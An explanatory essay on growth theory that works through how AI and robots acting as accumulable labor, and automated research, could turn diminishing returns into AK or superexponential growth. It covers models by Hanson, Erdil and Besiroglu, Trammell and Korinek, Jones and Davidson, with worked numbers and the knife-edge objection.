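# AI Labor That Can Be Built and Capital That Reproduces Itself: How Fast Could an Automated Economy Grow?

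## Why the supply of workers limits growth today

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived in that time, but none of them moved growth far from its trend (Jones 2025, *AI and Economic Growth*).

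Economists who study automation attribute much of this steadiness in growth to the fact that investment can produce more machines but not more workers. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots might change that. If machines could do the work that people do now, including building machines, an economy could use its output to build more workers as well as more equipment, and it might grow many times faster than rich economies do today. Whether it would, and how fast, depends on a few quantities, most of which appear in two short equations.

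### A second set of machines and no second crew

Suppose the owner of a factory with 100 machines and 100 workers orders 100 more machines. The machines arrive within months, but the owner cannot order another 100 workers. Hiring them from a competitor would leave the competitor's machines idle and the total number of workers in the economy unchanged. With 200 machines and 100 workers, the factory produces more because people wait less for a free machine and can leave more of each job to the equipment, but it does not produce twice as much.

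A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is a year's output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, vehicles, computers) and L is the number of workers. A is the level of technology, meaning how much the economy produces with given capital and workers. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and in competitive markets it equals capital owners' share of income, roughly a third.

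With α = 1/3, doubling the number of machines, K, raises output by 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Another hundred machines add 18% of the original output, and the hundred after that add about 15%. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to capital. To double output without adding workers, the owner needs eight times as many machines. Doubling both the machines and the crew also doubles output, because the two exponents add up to one. A second identical factory with an identical crew produces as much as the first.

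The Cobb–Douglas function probably overstates how much extra machines can raise output without extra workers. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input replaces another, as the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. The scarce input holds output back if the elasticity is below 1, while production can rely more and more on the abundant input if it is above 1. The more general constant-elasticity (CES) function allows other values, as the review *AI and jobs* (2025) explains. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the elasticity between capital and labor today at no more than 1, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5.

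The difference becomes large once machines are plentiful. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, in an economy where capital initially earns a third of income.

| Machines multiplied by | Same workers, elasticity 1 | Same workers, elasticity 0.5 | Workers multiplied too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.50 | 1,000 |

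At an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of machines would raise output by half and no more.

### Why saving more does not solve it

An economy gets its machines by not consuming everything it makes. The savings rate, s, is the share of output that it invests. Depreciation, δ, is the share of the capital stock that it loses each year to wear or obsolescence. The stock therefore changes each year by

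dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, owns capital worth 300, saves 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital annually. Its capital–output ratio, the value of its capital divided by the value of a year's output, is 3. It invests 25, of which 15 replaces lost capital and 10 adds to the stock. Capital therefore grows by 3.3%, and output by only a third of that. Replacement takes a growing share of investment as the stock rises, because output, and therefore investment, grows more slowly than capital. Growth stops when the capital–output ratio reaches the saving rate divided by the rate of capital loss, s/δ, which is 5. By then capital has slightly more than doubled and output is 29% higher, and both stay at that level if the workforce and technology don't change.

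Saving more raises this ceiling but does not remove it. If the same economy saved half its output, it would end up 41% richer than at the lower savings rate, but growth would again stop. A poor country well below its ceiling can grow fast for decades by adding machines and adopting techniques already developed elsewhere. The richest economies have less room to grow this way. In Jones's breakdown of American growth since 1950, changes in the capital–output ratio contribute essentially nothing to the 2% a year, because the capital stock, though it grew a great deal, only kept pace with output.

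That leaves workers (L) and technology (A). More workers raise total output and ensure that there is someone to run each new machine. Better technology raises output directly, and some of the extra output is then invested in more machines, which raises output again. With α = 1/3, a 1% rise in A eventually raises output per worker by 1.5%.

### Ideas also depend on people

Jones observes that an economy needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but all of them can use the same new idea at once. Similarly, a copied factory needs new machines and workers but can use the old blueprint. Doubling machines and workers therefore doubles output even with existing blueprints, and if the larger economy also finds better ones, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns.

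The blueprints have to come from somewhere, and so far they have come from people. The standard description, apart from a constant that sets the units, is the ideas equation:

dA/dt = A^φ · (researchers)^λ

The amount of new technology developed each year depends on how much already exists and how many people are looking for more.

- λ, the duplication exponent, describes how research output responds to more researchers working in parallel; at λ = 0.5, a hundred times the researchers give ten times the output, because many of them repeat each other's work.
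- φ, the ideas feedback, describes how the existing stock of technology affects the search: above 0, old discoveries make new ones easier, and below 0 they make them harder, as when the easy finds are gone.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, A^(φ−1) · (researchers)^λ. If φ is below 1, A^(φ−1) shrinks as technology advances, so growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays fixed.

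The evidence for φ below 1 is fairly strong. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found effort rising and output per researcher falling nearly everywhere. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones reads the data for the whole American economy as roughly consistent with φ = −2 if λ = 1. At those values, once technology has doubled, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

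These data let us estimate λ/(1−φ), at about one third, much more precisely than either λ or φ. A λ of 0.5 with a φ of −0.5, for example, also gives one third. This ambiguity matters little for explaining past growth, but it matters more for predicting what a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would do, because the immediate effect depends on λ alone.

If φ is below 1, steady growth in technology needs steady growth in the number of researchers. In the long run technology grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of the research workforce, and that workforce cannot forever outgrow the population. At a ratio of one third, a population that grows by 1% a year supports technological growth of about 0.33%. (Jones lets A multiply labor alone and not the whole product, so in his units this is also the growth of output per person.)

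Actual growth has been much faster than that, which the theory explains by other changes that also raised growth. Of the 2% a year since 1950, Jones attributes about 0.3 percentage points to population growth, 0.7 to a rising share of people in research, 0.5 to more schooling, 0.3 to a better match of people and resources to jobs, and 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work. He acknowledges that the estimates for research and matching are rough. But none of the last four changes can continue indefinitely. For example, the share of people in work cannot exceed 100%, and lifespan limits years of schooling. Without some new source of researchers, the theory implies that growth in rich countries will slow.

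The supply of workers thus limits growth in both production and research, because people have to operate the machines and find the new ideas. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary by the research organization Epoch AI, describes labor as probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. This argument leaves out factors that affect growth but are not in these equations, such as law and political institutions.

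### What would change if investment could produce workers

An input is accumulable if an economy can increase its stock by investing output in it. Machines are accumulable, but the human workforce today is not, since firms cannot produce more people and people in richer countries do not have more children. A robot or an AI system that does a person's job would serve as labor, but a firm could build it, own it and pay for more of it out of earnings, as it does with other capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026) call this artificial labor in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*.

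The factory owner could then order the second crew along with the second set of machines, and so could every other owner at the same time. The economy would move from the middle columns of the table to the last one.

The central claim has two versions. In the production-only version, machines replace workers in making goods and services, including more machines, while technology stands still or improves at its old pace. Returns to investment no longer diminish, so reinvestment alone can sustain a constant growth rate, known as AK growth. In the version that includes research, machines also replace human researchers. The number of researchers, now machines, then rises with output, and the better technology they develop raises output further. The growth rate itself may climb, which makes growth superexponential. Trammell and Korinek conclude from their review of growth models that fully automating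 production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it if people still had to do the production work.

Explosive growth means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

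A quantity that grows continuously at an annual rate g doubles in 0.693/g years. An economy growing at 2% a year therefore doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in 2.3 years. If the 30% is instead the increase from one annual figure to the next, doubling takes 2.6 years. At that rate, the economy would be nearly fourteen times as large after a decade, whereas at 2% it would be 22% larger.

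The main dispute is over how fully machines can replace workers. The models with the fastest growth often treat the two as perfect substitutes, and *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) objects that this requires an elasticity of substitution far above existing estimates. The objection holds for the machines that firms have bought so far, but it is weaker against machines that could do every job. Trammell and Korinek point out that a full substitute for a worker might already be feasible at a price that no firm would pay. In that case nobody would build any, and the measured elasticity would stay low because of cost.

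A harder difficulty is that machines may have to take over every task before growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks that are all essential, so total output stays finite even if most tasks can be done in unlimited amounts. In their simulations, growth explodes only when machines take over the last "weak link". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Automating nine tenths of the work may therefore bring far less than nine tenths of the acceleration that full automation would.

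### Evidence that bears on the claim

Growth theory can show that the claim follows from its assumptions, but other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether a real economy would behave this way. One test is to compare the equations with the long historical record of population and growth. Before about 1900, population tended to rise when output did, so labor could in a sense be accumulated, though slowly.

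For the production-only version, the practical question is how quickly a machine earns back what it cost to build. This payback time depends on what robots and computers cost, how long they last and how much they produce. But a robot also needs steel, chips, electricity and the factories that supply them. Input–output tables, in which statistical offices record what every industry buys from every other, include those supplies. Economists can use the tables to calculate a maximum growth rate, g*, which is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything left after replacing worn-out capital. People would have to choose to invest that much, so evidence on saving matters too. Simulations can trace how long an economy might take to get from today's mix of people and machines to an automated one.

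Experiments that add more copies of an AI system to the same problem can help estimate λ, which matters for the version that includes research. Biology and physics provide outer bounds. Jones notes that some bacteria can double every twenty minutes while nutrients last, so very fast self-copying is possible, at least for something that small with ample nutrients. Current statistics on investment, productivity and labor's share of income can show whether any of this has begun.

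## Growth models in which machines do all the production work

Suppose that a robot can do any job in the economy, including building robots, that each robot costs a fixed amount to build, and that technology is constant for now. Labor, the L in the production function Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), then includes robots as well as people, and after enough investment it consists almost entirely of robots.

### From diminishing returns to a constant growth rate

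An investor can now put money into equipment or into robots. The most productive split is the one at which the last dollar adds the same output either way. For a Cobb–Douglas function that means a share α for equipment and the remaining 1−α for robots, however large the total. Doubling total capital therefore doubles both the machines and the crew, and with them output. With K now standing for all capital, robots included, the production function shrinks to

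Y = A·K

The A here is output per year per unit of capital, the inverse of the capital–output ratio. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Capital still changes by investment minus wear, so dK/dt = s·A·K − δ·K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = s·A − δ

K no longer appears on the right-hand side. A larger capital stock loses more to wear each year, but it also produces proportionally more to replace the losses, so growth no longer slows as capital accumulates.

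*Perspectives on Growth Theory* (Solow 1994) traces the formula to the economists Harrod and Domar, who in the 1940s took output to be proportional to capital. In their model, if capital grew faster than the workforce and its productivity together, the economy would run out of people to operate the capital, and nothing kept the two rates equal. Robots that can do all the work remove this problem.

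With a capital–output ratio of 3, A is one third. At 5% depreciation the formula gives:

| Savings rate | Investment as a share of capital | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 42 years |
| 50% | 16.7% | 11.7% | 5.9 years |
| 100% | 33.3% | 28.3% | 2.4 years |

The bottom row is the maximum growth rate, g*, for these numbers, and in that economy nobody consumes anything. Even so, it only just qualifies as explosive: a continuous rate of 28.3% raises output by 33% from one year to the next. An economy that consumed more than about 6% of its output would fall short of 30%. At a savings rate that rich countries actually have, full automation would yield growth of 1.7%, which is slower than the world economy grows now. (It would continue without any new technology or any population growth, which today's growth would not.)

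Replacing workers with machines keeps a shortage of labor from slowing growth, but it doesn't determine how fast the economy grows. At a savings rate of 20%, growth of 30% a year requires capital that produces 1.75 times its own value annually, about five times what a capital-to-output ratio of 3 implies. The ratio for the whole economy may be too high for this purpose because it includes houses, which build nothing. It may also be too low because it leaves out the robots, whose work is done today by people, who aren't counted as capital. The case for very fast growth therefore depends on how productive the capital that does the work, including the robots, would be.

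### Machines that replace workers imperfectly

Growth can continue even if machines do not match people at everything. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, σ, is above 1, output per unit of capital falls towards a positive floor as machines multiply. The floor is a^(σ/(σ−1)) times the starting level, where a is capital's initial share of income. Growth then settles at the AK rate, with the floor in place of A, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

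An elasticity above 1 does not guarantee lasting growth, though, because the floor on output per unit of capital can be too low to cover wear. With an elasticity of 2 and a capital share of one third, the floor is one ninth of the starting level. An economy that starts with a capital–output ratio of 3 would eventually get only 0.037 units of output from each unit of capital, less than the 0.05 it loses to wear, and growth would stop even if people invested everything. If AI also made machines ten times as productive, the same economy could grow by about 13% a year while saving half its output.

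Machines could also replace people completely in one part of the economy and only partly elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build machines without help, while consumer goods still need people. Capital then grows at the AK rate. If consumer goods follow a Cobb–Douglas function, consumption grows at α times that rate, so if capital grew by 30% a year, consumption would grow by about 10%. If people are harder to replace in making consumer goods than the Cobb–Douglas function implies, their limited number still holds consumption back, however fast the machines multiply.

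### Hanson's estimates

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) is an early attempt to quantify economic growth under full automation. Hanson, an economist, chose assumptions meant to keep his growth estimate low. His production function gives labor an exponent of 0.25, computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, unlike in an AK model. In the model, computers that can substitute for people add to the supply of labor, and the price of computers halves every two years.

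Before automation, general technology contributes 1 percentage point to this economy's growth, population 0.4 and cheaper computers 0.7. Hanson divides the total by one minus the exponents on capital and computers, because extra output pays for more of both. That gives 2.1/0.48, or 4.3% a year. After automation, computers take over labor's exponent. Their falling price now contributes 9.4 points instead of 0.7, the divisor shrinks to 0.23, and growth rises to 45% a year, with a doubling time of 18 months. If jobs that only humans can do keep an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles in 27 months.

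Nearly all of this acceleration comes from computer prices falling at a continuous rate of 35% a year. If they stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of 4.3% after automation, no faster than before. The result also depends heavily on how close the exponents are to one. When Hanson raised them by a fifth, the doubling time fell below six months. Although he meant to be conservative, he left out depreciation and assumed new capital was productive as soon as it was bought.

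He later made a simpler argument in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers grows slowly. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy might double every month or so in an AK model.

A monthly doubling is a continuous growth rate of about 830% a year. Even if all output were reinvested, capital would have to produce its own value in about six weeks, against three years in the example above. Hanson gives no source for the speed of factories, and a single factory is a poor guide to the whole supply chain. Suppose a plant worth $100 million ships $400 million of machines a year and buys $300 million of steel, parts and power to make them. It ships its own value in machines every three months, but it adds only $100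 million of value a year, and its suppliers need plants of their own. Input–output tables can correct for this.

### The stock of digital workers

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the productivity of capital from the price of an artificial worker. Their model keeps technology at the level that American data for 2019 imply, with 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital producing $20 trillion a year. Labor has an exponent of 0.7. Investors can add an AI worker, as productive as an average American one, for c dollars. Growth is fastest if 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other capital, and before depreciation it then comes to

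g ≈ 1,262 · s / c^0.7

Erdil and Besiroglu set c by taking an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and calculating that this much computing costs about $15,000. The formula then reduces to g ≈ 1.5·s, which gives growth of 30% a year at a savings rate of 20%. If capital loses 30% of its value each year, the economy needs a savings rate of 40% to still grow 30% a year, and some East Asian economies have reached that rate. In AK terms, A is 1.5, about five times the ratio of output to capital in the American data, and the whole difference comes from the low cost of workers.

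Firms would start buying robots at a much higher price than the one at which robots make growth explosive. In a similar model, Trammell and Korinek show that robots become worth buying once capital per worker exceeds α/(1−α) times the cost of a robot. The American figures imply about $390,000 of capital per worker. With α at 0.3, a robot that could do everything a worker does would then be worth buying at up to about $900,000, if it lasted as long as other capital and cost nothing extra to run. That is sixty times the $15,000 in the growth calculation. At most prices between the two, automation would be profitable without making growth explosive.

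Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 per AI worker looks too low for their growth calculation. They start from a data-center chip that costs $30,000 and uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years. At the utilization they assume, the chip does the work of about 1.6 brains, so each worker costs $37,500 for three years, or $12,500 a year. Their figure is therefore roughly the cost of one year of an AI worker's time, but the growth formula requires the cost of adding a worker who stays. At $37,500, growth with a 20% savings rate is about 16% before depreciation. With 30% depreciation, explosive growth would require a savings rate of about 76%, rather than 40%.

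Falling prices could make up for this fairly soon. Erdil and Besiroglu put the halving time of hardware prices at about two and a half years, at which rate the correction costs a little over three years of progress. Other uncertainties are larger:

- If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second, which is within the range of estimates they cite, an AI worker costs ten times as much, and growth at a 20% savings rate is about 6% before depreciation.
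- The calculation prices a mind without a body. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each when they wrote. Adding that to the $15,000 brings growth down to about 7%.
- Demand for billions of AI workers might push up the price of chips, which the calculation holds constant.
- In the other direction, developers can copy the most capable AI worker without limit, and better software might do the same work with less computing.

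Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the objection that this growth would have to come from higher output per person rather than from more people. When a population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want the same things. AI workers are not consumers in this model, so without new technology, people would have to consume more of the goods that already exist. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this would make explosive growth considerably harder if AI did not speed up research. They reply that most people live far below the standard of the richest people in their own countries, and that raising everyone to that level would multiply output many times with existing products.

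Construction delays matter less, at least at these speeds. Erdil and Besiroglu model them by letting actual investment catch up gradually with saving. With a typical lag of one year, growth of 30% falls to about 24%, and with a lag of a little over three years it falls to about 19%. The effect is much larger on Hanson's monthly doublings, which a one-year lag would stretch to more than three months in the same model.

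### Better technology and a fixed resource

So far A has stayed constant. If technology improves steadily, A rises and the growth rate rises with it, because g = s·A − δ. Growth becomes superexponential even though technology improves no faster than before. Trammell and Korinek add that inventors would have more reason to improve A once labor no longer limited what machines could produce.

The growth rate can rise slowly. If A improves by 1% a year in the economy with a capital–output ratio of 3 and a savings rate of 20%, growth starts at 1.7% and takes 70 years to reach 8.4%. In an economy that starts with 30% growth, the rate rises much faster in percentage points because each 1% improvement applies to a larger number.

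Land and natural resources complicate this, because investment cannot produce more of them. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5% and see no clear upward trend. Suppose the share is exactly 5% and that production is Cobb–Douglas in land, W, and everything else:

Y = A·K^0.95·W^0.05

W does not grow. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, because people invest a constant share of output. The growth rate of output, g_Y, is therefore the growth rate of technology, g_A, plus 0.95 times itself:

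g_Y = g_A + 0.95·g_Y, so g_Y = g_A / 0.05 = 20·g_A

Technical progress of 1% a year thus supports growth of 20% a year. In today's economy, where labor is the limiting factor instead of land, the multiplier is only 1.5. The fixed resource still keeps the growth rate from rising forever, but because its share is so small, the limit is more than ten times as high as the one labor sets now.

The multiplier of 20 applies only in the long run. Growth of 20% a year at a savings rate of 20% requires a capital–output ratio of 0.8. If the ratio starts at 3, better technology has to bring it down, and if technology improves by 1% a year, growth takes more than a century to reach even 10%. For the first few decades, growth again depends mainly on how productive capital is at the start.

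### The knife-edge objection

An AK model's constant growth rate requires output to rise exactly in proportion to capital. If output is capital raised to some power, with technology fixed, the exponent must be exactly 1. If it is 0.95, output per unit of capital keeps falling, and growth eventually stops. If it is 1.05, growth accelerates without limit and output becomes infinite at a definite date.

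Steady growth requires an exponent on capital of exactly 1, and Solow compared expecting that value to believing in the tooth fairy. In his example, with an exponent of 1.05, a savings rate of 10% and capital worth one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. An exponent of 1.05 means that 20% more capital brings 21% more output instead of 20%, a difference that economists might be unable to detect in data. Stagnation, steady growth and infinite output therefore follow from assumptions that economists could not tell apart with any available measurement.

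The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) turns this objection against forecasts of growth from AI, including Erdil and Besiroglu's, and calls their result a trivial consequence of the knife edge. It also points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made an additional worker worth very little. Qatar's example is less damaging, since it shows what happens when a country adds workers faster than everything they work with, while in an AK economy investors add both. (Erdil and Besiroglu have a separate argument that works with exponents well below 1, but it depends on automated research.)

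Solow was criticizing models in which people still did the work. In those models, constant returns to capital alone would have been a coincidence. Once machines do the work, we have reason to expect an exponent on capital near 1, because investors can copy the whole factory, including the machines that staff it. Solow's objection still partly holds because some inputs, such as land and ores, cannot be copied, which pushes the exponent below 1.

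How much that matters depends on how many times capital doubles. If fixed inputs have a share f, each doubling of capital multiplies output per unit of capital by 2^(−f), so this ratio halves after 1/f doublings. The table shows an economy whose capital initially grows by 30% a year, with 5% depreciation and no technical progress.

| Share of fixed inputs | Doublings until output per unit of capital halves | Capital growth after 5 doublings | Capital growth after 10 doublings |
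|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 28.8% | 27.7% |
| 5% | 20 | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| 67% (labor today) | 1.5 | none | none |

With a 5% share, ten doublings, which multiply capital about a thousandfold, take 29 years instead of 23. The objection is right about the distant future, when exponents of 0.95 and 1 produce very different outcomes, but it matters little over the first several doublings. McCallum (1996), in *Neoclassical vs. Endogenous Growth Analysis*, similarly concluded that the exact parameter values this family of models needs are very unlikely, but that the models' predictions may still be reasonably accurate.

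Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, argue that even permanent growth does not require an exact exponent, only that the return to adding more of an input stays above some positive floor, as it does with an elasticity above 1. They make this case for knowledge, but grant that for physical capital, with labor or land fixed, a return that shrinks to zero might seem reasonable.

The table's weak point is its Cobb–Douglas form, which keeps the share of fixed inputs constant as they become scarcer. With an elasticity of 0.8 between fixed inputs and everything else, a 5% share caps output at 160,000 times its starting level, which is hardly a constraint. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cap is 20 times the starting level, or a little over four doublings. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates for energy are often well below 1 over short periods and rise considerably over longer ones.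 An economy that doubled every two or three years would have little time to adjust, so the short-run values may be the relevant ones.

These caps apply to inputs that cannot grow at all, and use of the main candidates, land and energy, can still grow. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, so they could double six times. Energy use could grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before it matched the sunlight that reaches the planet. At 30% a year, with no gain in efficiency, the economy would use up the land in about 14 years and the sunlight in about 23.

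## Growth models in which machines also do the research

In the models so far, technology either was fixed or improved at a rate that did not depend on output. If machines can do research too, the economy can spend part of its output on AI researchers. The better techniques they find raise output, which lets the economy add more researchers.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Two equations describe this loop. Machines do all the work of production, but inputs that cannot grow, such as land, still play a small part, so output is Y = A·K^α with α slightly below 1. Research follows the ideas equation from the first section, except that the number of researchers is now proportional to capital:

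dA/dt = A^φ · K^λ

If this economy grows at a steady rate and invests a constant share of its output, capital and output grow at the same rate, g_Y. Each equation then links g_Y to the growth rate of technology, g_A.

- Production gives g_Y = g_A/(1−α). With α = 0.95 this is the multiplier of 20 from the example with land.
- Research gives g_A = λ/(1−φ) · g_Y, because in the long run technology grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of the research workforce.

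Putting the second into the first gives

g_Y = [λ/(1−φ)] / (1−α) · g_Y

A positive growth rate can satisfy this only if the fraction is exactly 1. If it is below 1, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before, and growth fades. If it is above 1, each trip adds more, so no steady rate exists and growth keeps accelerating. The condition for superexponential growth is therefore

α + λ/(1−φ) > 1

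The first term is the return to more capital with unchanged technology. The second is the improvement in technology that the same capital eventually produces through research.

The aggregate estimate of Bloom and colleagues implies a λ/(1−φ) of about one third. With α = 0.95, α + λ/(1−φ) is about 1.28, well above the threshold of 1. A 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 20% more capital, and 20% more AI researchers eventually improve technology by another 6.7%. The table shows how this gain depends on α.

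| Exponent on capital in production (α) | λ/(1−φ) needed for acceleration | Gain per trip around the loop if λ/(1−φ) is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (capital's share today) | above 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | above 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | above 0.10 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | above 0.05 | 6.7 |

In the top row, machines do all the research but people still do the production work, and growth does not keep accelerating. This fits Trammell and Korinek's view that automating research might not be enough without automating production.

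Even with a gain of 6.7, the acceleration can take decades. In the last section's economy with a capital–output ratio of 3 that saves half its output, suppose technology improves by 1% a year at the start, with α = 0.95, λ = 1 and φ = −2. Output grows by 12% a year at first, and growth passes 30% after about 27 years. If people kept doing the research and technology kept improving by 1% a year, growth would be only about 14% by then.

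Erdil and Besiroglu made this increasing-returns argument in their 2023 review. They reasoned that once AI can supply labor, then labor, capital and technology can all grow with output, and only natural resources cannot. Because of increasing returns, growth can then accelerate even if the exponents on labor and capital add up to well below 1. At the time, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Tom Davidson's earlier Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, similarly argues that explosive growth could occur by 2100 if automation comes fast enough to produce increasing returns to capital and technology alone.

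### How far to trust the estimate of one third

Economists infer λ/(1−φ) by comparing the growth rates of technology and research effort. If technology grew a third as fast as research effort over several decades, the ratio is about one third. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same inference for AI software. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the ratio is above 1, and automated researchers could set off a software explosion even with a fixed stock of computers.

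There are several reasons to treat the figure for the whole economy as rough:

- Measured technology is whatever growth remains after accounting for capital and labor. It therefore includes changes that did not come from research, such as a better match of people to jobs, and it includes the benefits of research done abroad.
- The estimate averages over very different fields. The density of computer chips rose by about 35% a year for four decades while the number of researchers working on it grew by about 7%, which gives a ratio of about 5.
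- Jones's version of technology multiplies labor alone. In the equation used here it multiplies the whole product, and converting the estimate lowers it from 0.33 to about 0.22.
- The data come from human researchers whose numbers grew by a few percent a year. For a sudden jump in research effort λ matters separately, and the ratio does not determine it.

The last point affects the timing more than the threshold. With λ = 0.5 and φ = −0.5, which also give a ratio of one third, the example economy takes about 38 years instead of 27 to reach 30% growth.

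The form of the ideas equation may also be wrong, because it allows enough researchers to produce any amount of progress, however limited each one is. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* defends the equation as simple and reasonably accurate in its predictions for many purposes, and thinks its errors could go in either direction.

If α is 0.95, none of this matters much for whether growth accelerates. The ratio only has to exceed 0.05, so growth would still accelerate if the estimate were six times too high. Uncertainty about α matters more, because α falls over time if fixed inputs are hard to replace. At a ratio of one third, growth stops accelerating once α falls to two thirds.

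### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two ways growth could keep accelerating. In what they call a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a definite date.

The last section's AK economy with steadily improving technology is an example of the first type. Automating research can produce the second type, because A then grows faster as output rises.

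Output could double infinitely often in a limited time if each doubling took a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, all of them together take 50 years. The first ten doublings, which multiply output about a thousandfold, take about 45 years, and the infinitely many others take the remaining five.

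No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a Type II explosion can only be an approximation. The equations leave out the time it takes to build things and assume that the remaining fixed inputs are easy to economize on. If land and energy use had to grow in proportion to output, the economy in this example would reach the last section's limit for land (six doublings) after 37 years and its limit for energy (ten doublings) after 45. The date of infinite output is therefore best read as a rough upper bound on how long growth could keep accelerating.

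The condition α + λ/(1−φ) > 1 leads to a Type II explosion. Aghion and colleagues stated a more general version, in which machines do only part of the work, but the last step of their proof was wrong. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. In December 2025 the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a shorter one, which Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, reproduces. It replaces capital and technology with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Without depreciation, and leaving out constants, the loop becomes

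dk/dt = a^(1/(1−φ)) and da/dt = k^(λ/(1−α))

The product of the two exponents is the gain from one pass through the feedback loop. If it is above 1, a eventually increases at a rate at least proportional to a power of itself with an exponent above 1, so it becomes infinite in finite time. Depreciation slows this but does not change the threshold, because it subtracts only an amount proportional to k, which the feedback eventually exceeds.

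Aghion and colleagues' examples are more favorable to an explosion than the aggregate data are. In one, machines do all the research and people do all the production. With λ = 1, output becomes infinite if φ is above 0, but the data suggest a φ of about −2. In another, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and φ is 0.5. Output also explodes in this example, but it would not if φ were −2.

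Another of their examples is an AI that keeps improving its own intelligence. Even if its intelligence becomes unlimited, output may rise only modestly, because production also requires physical tasks. Output explodes only if physical tasks are not essential or the AI can also rapidly make them more productive.

### An explosion with 13% of tasks automated

By the condition above, growth takes off only when machines do most of the work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find much lower thresholds. Their model has several research sectors, including AI algorithms and computing hardware, instead of one stock of technology, and progress in one sector helps the others. Better algorithms make AI workers more productive, AI workers help design better chips, and better chips run more AI workers. Davidson and colleagues call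 this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Whether growth explodes depends on labor's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and what share of tasks AI performs. In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues report that growth explodes if AI takes over 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the long-run growth rate doubles. They also find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in final goods production.

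A simplified calculation shows where such low numbers come from. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work people do in both production and research, capital in its other uses earns a third of income, and production is Cobb–Douglas. If computers never improved and the return to research were one third, the aggregate figure, growth would explode only once f passed 67%.

Now let AI workers also improve the chips they run on, with the ratio of 5 from the chip data. The number of AI workers, N, grows both because the economy buys more computers and because each computer gets better:

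g_N = g_K + 5f·g_N, so g_N = g_K/(1−5f)

At f = 10%, the number of AI workers grows twice as fast as the capital used to buy them. Growth explodes if f/(1−5f) > 2/3, which happens once f exceeds about 15%. At f = 8%, long-run growth is about 1.9 times its level without AI. This is close to the published results, even though the calculation leaves out AI software. The threshold falls from 67% to 15% entirely because chips have improved so much faster than the research effort behind them has grown.

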